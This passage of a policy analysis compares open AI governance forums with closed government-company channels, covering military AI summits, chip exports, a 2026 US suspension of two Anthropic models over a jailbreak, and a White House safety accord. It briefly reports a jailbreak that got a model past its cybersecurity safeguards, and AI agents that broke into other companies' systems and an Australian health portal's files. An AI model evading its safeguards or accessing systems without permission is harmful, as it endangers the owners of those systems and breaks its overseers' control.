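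Even so, a law changes what happens to a company that does nothing. Mistral could miss the Seoul deadline and still give a keynote speech, but a large developer that published no framework would be breaking California law.

### How to check the next round

Finding out whether companies keep their pledges depends mostly on access to information they hold. An independent auditor could inspect a developer's security and test results in confidence, then publish whether each promise was kept, partly kept or broken. This would show whether companies scored poorly on securing model weights because their protection is weak or because they disclose little about it. Companies could help the auditor by listing every pledge beside what they did about it, as Anthropic does on a page that Wang and colleagues recommend to others.

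It is harder to find out whether a pledge changed anything. The best evidence would be a company delaying or cancelling a release because a model had crossed a threshold, while competitors went ahead with theirs. Records of release decisions would show whether this has ever happened. Researchers could also compare signatories with companies that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but these differ from most signatories in so many other ways that the comparison would be weak.

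Successive drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with interviews with the staff who wrote them, could show whether pledges made their way into law, and whether the wording came from the Seoul text or from the companies' own policies. Lobbyists' letters would show how often companies cited their pledges as a reason to delay legislation, and whether lawmakers removed anything as a result.

The Swiss government could collect some of this evidence before the Geneva summit in June 2027. It could ask each company that wants to sign a new pledge to report first on what it did to keep the Seoul pledge, and it could publish the answers. Mistral and Z.ai would then have to produce a framework, explain why they had none, or decline to sign.

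## Can open forums handle security questions?

AI companies publish little about how they protect their models' weights, and an open meeting is a bad place to ask them for more, since the details would help a thief. The World Economic Forum's projects on cybercrime and DNA screening mostly avoided this problem, because cybercrime researchers could use public sources and DNA suppliers could check orders on their own premises. Work on rules for military AI, chip exports and dangerous models can rarely use either approach.

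### Four requirements

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into software that most hospitals use. The developer has to tell the government which software is vulnerable without alerting potential attackers, so the exchange must be confidential. If the developer wants to release the model anyway, somebody needs the authority to stop it. Officials also need a way to check whether the safeguards work, because the developer has a financial reason to say they do. Finally, the two sides need lasting contact, so that when the next model arrives a few months later, its engineers can call officials who remember the last one.

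The table compares an open forum with both talks between states and a closed channel between a government and companies, such as an agreement to test models before release.

| | Open forum | Closed government–company channel | State-to-state talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Poor in open session, better in private side meetings | Good, through contracts and security clearances | Good towards the public, but rivals hide a lot from each other |
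| Authority to bind | None | Strong over companies within the government's reach | Strong if states ratify a treaty, otherwise political |
| Verification | Relies on what companies and states choose to report | Officials can test the model themselves | Very hard without inspections |
| Lasting contact | Usually yearly, and often dependent on finding a host | Potentially daily, while relations are good | Possible for decades, but governments can break it off |

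In theory, a closed channel between government and companies works best, but only for companies the government has power over. The United States can test an American model and delay its release, but it can't do either with a Chinese model. Talks between states could cover both countries' models if each government let its rival inspect something it would rather keep secret.

### The summits on military AI

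In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments, and states can endorse a non-binding document at the end.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
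| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, about 40 later | No | No |

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that 85 countries attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, so fewer than half supported its document. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from the Singapore school where Tan and Ang work, counted 40 endorsements.

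The 2026 document asked for more than its predecessors. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". No state officially explained its decision, but Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) links the absence of the United States, China, Russia and Israel to the shift to specific measures. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

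Bad timing may have mattered as much. The summit came two weeks after the quarrel over Greenland, and several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitate. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept them. Yet Britain and France signed, as did Ukraine, which was at war, so some countries with a lot to lose evidently found the text tolerable.

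The document's omissions are more revealing than the number of signatures. According to RSIS, it took up only two of the five core recommendations that an expert commission attached to REAIM had made in September 2025. It left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as well as a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts, both of which would have provided lasting contact. The summit also ended without confirming that there would be another summit or naming a host for it.

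A formal body, the UN General Assembly, did little better on nuclear weapons. In 2025 it adopted a resolution on the risks of combining them with AI, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

Meanwhile, governments were settling some of the same questions in contracts. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* (Frenkel and Swanson) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk in March 2026, after tense talks over how the military could use the company's AI in warfare. Anthropic sued. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) records that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Those agreements probably affect what American forces do with AI more directly than the A Coruña document would have, even if the United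 States had signed it.

REAIM still had some effect on formal diplomacy. The Netherlands and South Korea brought ideas from the summits to every UN member by sponsoring General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second resolution called for three days of informal exchanges between states in Geneva in June 2026.

The summit in A Coruña also included a closed meeting. UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office met industry representatives there under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Microsoft, Hitachi America and a Japanese defence technology foundation had helped to prepare the voluntary industry guidelines under discussion. The group talked about possible misuse of military AI and gaps in testing. Companies would probably have said much less about either topic in the main hall, so an open forum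 can provide some confidentiality by holding a closed session.

### Why the Global Dialogue leaves military AI out

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoids most of these arguments because its mandate excludes military uses (Digital Watch, *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*). Rival powers can probably attend more easily because they don't have to defend their weapons in front of companies and campaigners.

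But the restriction divides some subjects awkwardly. Delegates at the Dialogue may discuss how a bank can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its systems, but an army's use of the same model belongs to the UN's separate work on disarmament and cybersecurity. Many of the engineers who understand such a model are better represented at the Dialogue than at the cyber talks, where states blocked 50 outside organisations in 2026.

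The UN could reduce the damage by having the two processes exchange unclassified findings. For example, the Dialogue's scientific panel could describe how well models find software flaws without discussing any particular army. Diplomats in the cyber talks would then at least start from the same facts.

### The chip dispute at Davos

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to slow China's development of military and frontier AI.

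At Davos on 20 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the sale of advanced AI chips to China and compared the chips to nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. On 13 January, the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials would consider export applications case by case instead of normally refusing them.

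Amodei was criticising a decision that the president and the Commerce Department had already made, and the new policy was still in force when the meeting ended. Congress could have overruled it with a law, and China could have limited the trade by telling its companies not to buy. The World Economic Forum could only provide a place to discuss the policy.

Speaking at Davos had some value because the public heard an argument that companies often make to officials in private. Listeners could also consider the speaker's interests. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, while Nvidia earns money by selling them. But the most important facts were unavailable there, including what American intelligence agencies know about the Chinese army's use of chips and whether an approved customer would keep the chips it bought.

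### Early access to frontier models

Concern in Washington grew after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up a process for examining such models before release.

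Under the order, officials create a classified test of what models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials and developers also design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. Rules on nondisclosure, cybersecurity and spies among staff protect the developer's secrets.

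This arrangement provides confidentiality, a means of verification and regular contact. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security argues that the administration could lawfully have created such a system only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress.

### The order against Anthropic

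Ten days later the Commerce Department found that it could use export control law. In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, to two new models, Fable 5, which was on general release, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

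Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, known flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

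The government's side is harder to reconstruct. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the order came after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have prevented. An anonymous White House official said export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In an open letter, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's account of the danger, but they could not have known what else, if anything, the government had seen.

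On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards and future model releases, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report that the department kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

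OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that same week at the government's request and gave access only to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The company launched the model more widely after officials approved in July.

The episode confirms that a closed channel can have great authority, since a single letter removed within hours a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which no forum could do. The channel met the other requirements less well. Government officials and outside groups had spent weeks testing Fable 5 with Anthropic before its release, and the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with the company, but they still could not agree on how dangerous one jailbreak was. Confidentiality is supposed to let the parties speak frankly, but by Anthropic's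 account, officials withheld the details from the company that would have had to fix the problem.

### The White House accord

Trump and technology executives signed a broader agreement on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026), the companies promised to establish voluntary standards, work with independent auditors, and try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The executives had met Trump over a closed-door lunch and then stood behind him on the White House driveway while he answered reporters' questions for half an hour.

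On 3 December officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to agree on next steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for checking that the models do not get into systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have independent board members review their compliance.

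Like the Seoul commitments, the accord is voluntary, but it sets earlier deadlines for outside checks than a summit probably would have. Companies may also take it more seriously because the government asking for it had shut down Anthropic's models in June. The auditors' independence will need monitoring, since the companies hire them. None of the steps CNA lists requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

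| 2026 | Decision | Who made it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Consider sales of H200 chips to China case by case | Commerce Department, after the president's announcement | The rule |
| 2 June | Set up early government access to models | President | The order, but not the framework built on it |
| 12 June | Suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Anthropic's statement and press reports |
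| 30 June | Lift the controls | Commerce Department, after talks with Anthropic | Press reports of a letter |
| 29 September | Sign the accord | President and companies | The text |
| 3 December | Set deadlines for auditors and controls | Officials and six companies | A White House statement |

None of these decisions came from a multi-stakeholder forum. Companies took part in several, but civil society had no recognised role in any.

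### Talks between the United States and China

American officials can shut down American AI models themselves but need China's agreement to limit Chinese ones. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the two countries agreed on a new official dialogue on AI.

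The Lima statement is short and has no means of verification. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system, and neither would allow it. Even so, the two presidents agreed on a point close to the one REAIM later left out of its document. Unlike a summit's organisers, each president could also give orders to his own armed forces.

Unofficial talks may have contributed to the Lima statement. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and security since 2019. There, a retired general can ask how the other side would interpret a particular use of AI, and later tell serving officials what he heard, without committing his government to anything. The experts had been meeting for five years by the time of the statement, so some influence is plausible, but the timing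 does not prove it.

REAIM gave the Tsinghua group a chance to share this work more widely. During the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR met the centre's representatives and discussed the track 2 dialogue, further cooperation, and confidence-building measures (steps that make dangerous misunderstandings less likely, such as warning a rival before a test). The meeting was a modest result, but it was contact that can't be seen in the list of signatures, because China had declined to endorse the summit's document.

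Official talks between the US and China are hard to sustain because either government can suspend them over Taiwan or trade, when the need for contact may be greatest. Experts can stay in touch more easily because their meetings carry less political meaning, but they cannot order anyone to stand down in a crisis.

### Scrutiny of closed channels

The argument against leaving security to closed channels is that outsiders can't tell whether officials use their power well. The US government became noticeably more secretive during 2026. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test their models before release. Within a week it removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

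The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, had done much of the government's testing and published some of its results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told it to stop publishing assessments while they put the June order into effect. Researchers, foreign governments and companies deciding which model to buy had been able to read those assessments.

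The administration reportedly completed its framework for early access in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued four federal agencies for the unclassified parts. A White House spokesperson said that the parts being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

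In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the secret framework and the June export controls together amount to licensing. A company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product will not feel free to refuse a request. Conner warns that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or delay a company that had annoyed the president. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect such abuses while the rules are unpublished.

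Conner (2026) adds in a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, that it is still unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes a narrower complaint, that Congress needs to read the framework while writing laws on the same subject.

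Most of these critics accept some secrecy. Conner thinks the government may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls review before release reasonable in principle. She points out that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds for products such as encryption software, so that companies know whether the rules apply to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the abilities that trigger a review and keeping the test questions secret.

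There is little security reason to keep most procedures secret, because knowing about a time limit or a right of appeal doesn't help an attacker. Publishing thresholds is slightly riskier, because a developer might design a model to fall just below one, but officials could keep the right to examine models close to the threshold.

### Countries outside the channel

A closed national channel also shuts out countries that depend on the product. The June order against Anthropic's models affected users worldwide, but according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, it was an unpublished letter that never appeared in the official journal of US regulations. At a G7 summit lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron of France said the ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage both the economies that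 build on American AI and the American companies.

Even close allies can lose access to new AI models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. A few months earlier, the institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Anthropic had already declined to submit one model to the institute within the previous month. British officials played down the effect and said they were working closely with Washington.

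The United States argued that models should be secure before companies share them with partners. Waiting a few weeks for reviews may be sensible, but if they take longer, British hospitals and banks could be relying on a model that Britain's own experts have not had time to examine.

Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a government health data portal in June, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The American executive order gives no role to a foreign government in Australia's position, even though its citizens may be among the first harmed when a review misses something. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the wider change as a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access away from open politics.

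### What forums can still contribute

Defenders of open forums can argue that a summit helps to create the bodies that run classified tests, even if it should not run them itself. Britain launched its testing institute at the Bletchley summit in 2023, alongside the statement on safety testing. The government would probably have set up a similar body without the summit, since it had announced the institute a week earlier. But the summit gave the institute immediate recognition from other governments and from the companies whose models it wanted to test.

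The White House's request in September 2026 showed how fragile that arrangement was. The institute depended on voluntary access to American models, and an agreement made at a forum could not secure that access once Washington objected. Britain would need a firm agreement with the United States or its own legal power over companies that sell in Britain.

Shared terms developed at a forum may remain useful after it ends. When REAIM's supporters took their ideas to the General Assembly, diplomats did not have to begin by arguing about what responsible military AI meant. Kenya hosted regional consultations in 2024 and 2025, which let African officials discuss the subject before the UN talks grew. A small defence ministry that buys an AI system can use REAIM's recommendations on testing as a checklist, even if the United States never endorses them.

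Public pressure is the least certain of the benefits. Macron could raise the June order in front of the president who controlled it and the executive whose company had lost its product. The controls ended less than two weeks later, but Frenkel and Swanson attribute this to weeks of deliberation between Anthropic and the Commerce Department over safeguards. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic warned the UN Security Council about increasingly powerful AI and urged governments to work together. That same week, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

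Forums seem most useful for discussing the parts of security policy that are not secret. A delegate in Geneva can reasonably ask who may suspend a model, how long a review lasts, whether a company can appeal, and how quickly officials will warn other countries about a dangerous flaw. A government can answer these questions in public without revealing any test results. If it refused, other countries would learn something about how far they can rely on its companies' models.

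### What would settle the dispute

The US government could settle part of the argument by reporting how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took, and how many releases it delayed or changed. It could give the classified details to congressional committees and let an independent inspector with security clearance reconstruct how officials decided on the June order. If the inspector found that officials had evidence of a serious threat that Anthropic and its supporters had not seen, the case for a closed channel would be much stronger. If officials had only the few minor flaws that Anthropic described, critics would be right that secrecy had hidden a poor decision.

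The American and British governments could also test the same model separately and then exchange results in confidence. They would learn whether a second team finds dangers that the first one missed. If the second team often did, this would show that excluding allies reduces safety.

REAIM's defenders need evidence from inside defence ministries. Researchers could compare countries that endorsed the 2026 document with similar countries that attended but did not endorse it, and look for later changes in how they buy, test and authorise military AI. They could start with the national policies and practices that UNIDIR has already collected from the regional consultations. They would have to account for the likelihood that governments already planning such changes were the most willing to sign.

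The best evidence on the American and Chinese talks would come from an incident, such as an AI agent from one country getting into a power company's network in the other. Investigators could later establish whether officials used a contact or procedure from earlier talks, whether those talks were official or track 2, and whether using it changed what officials did in the first few hours. Governments might keep most of that record secret for years, but they could say fairly soon whether anyone had contacted the other side.
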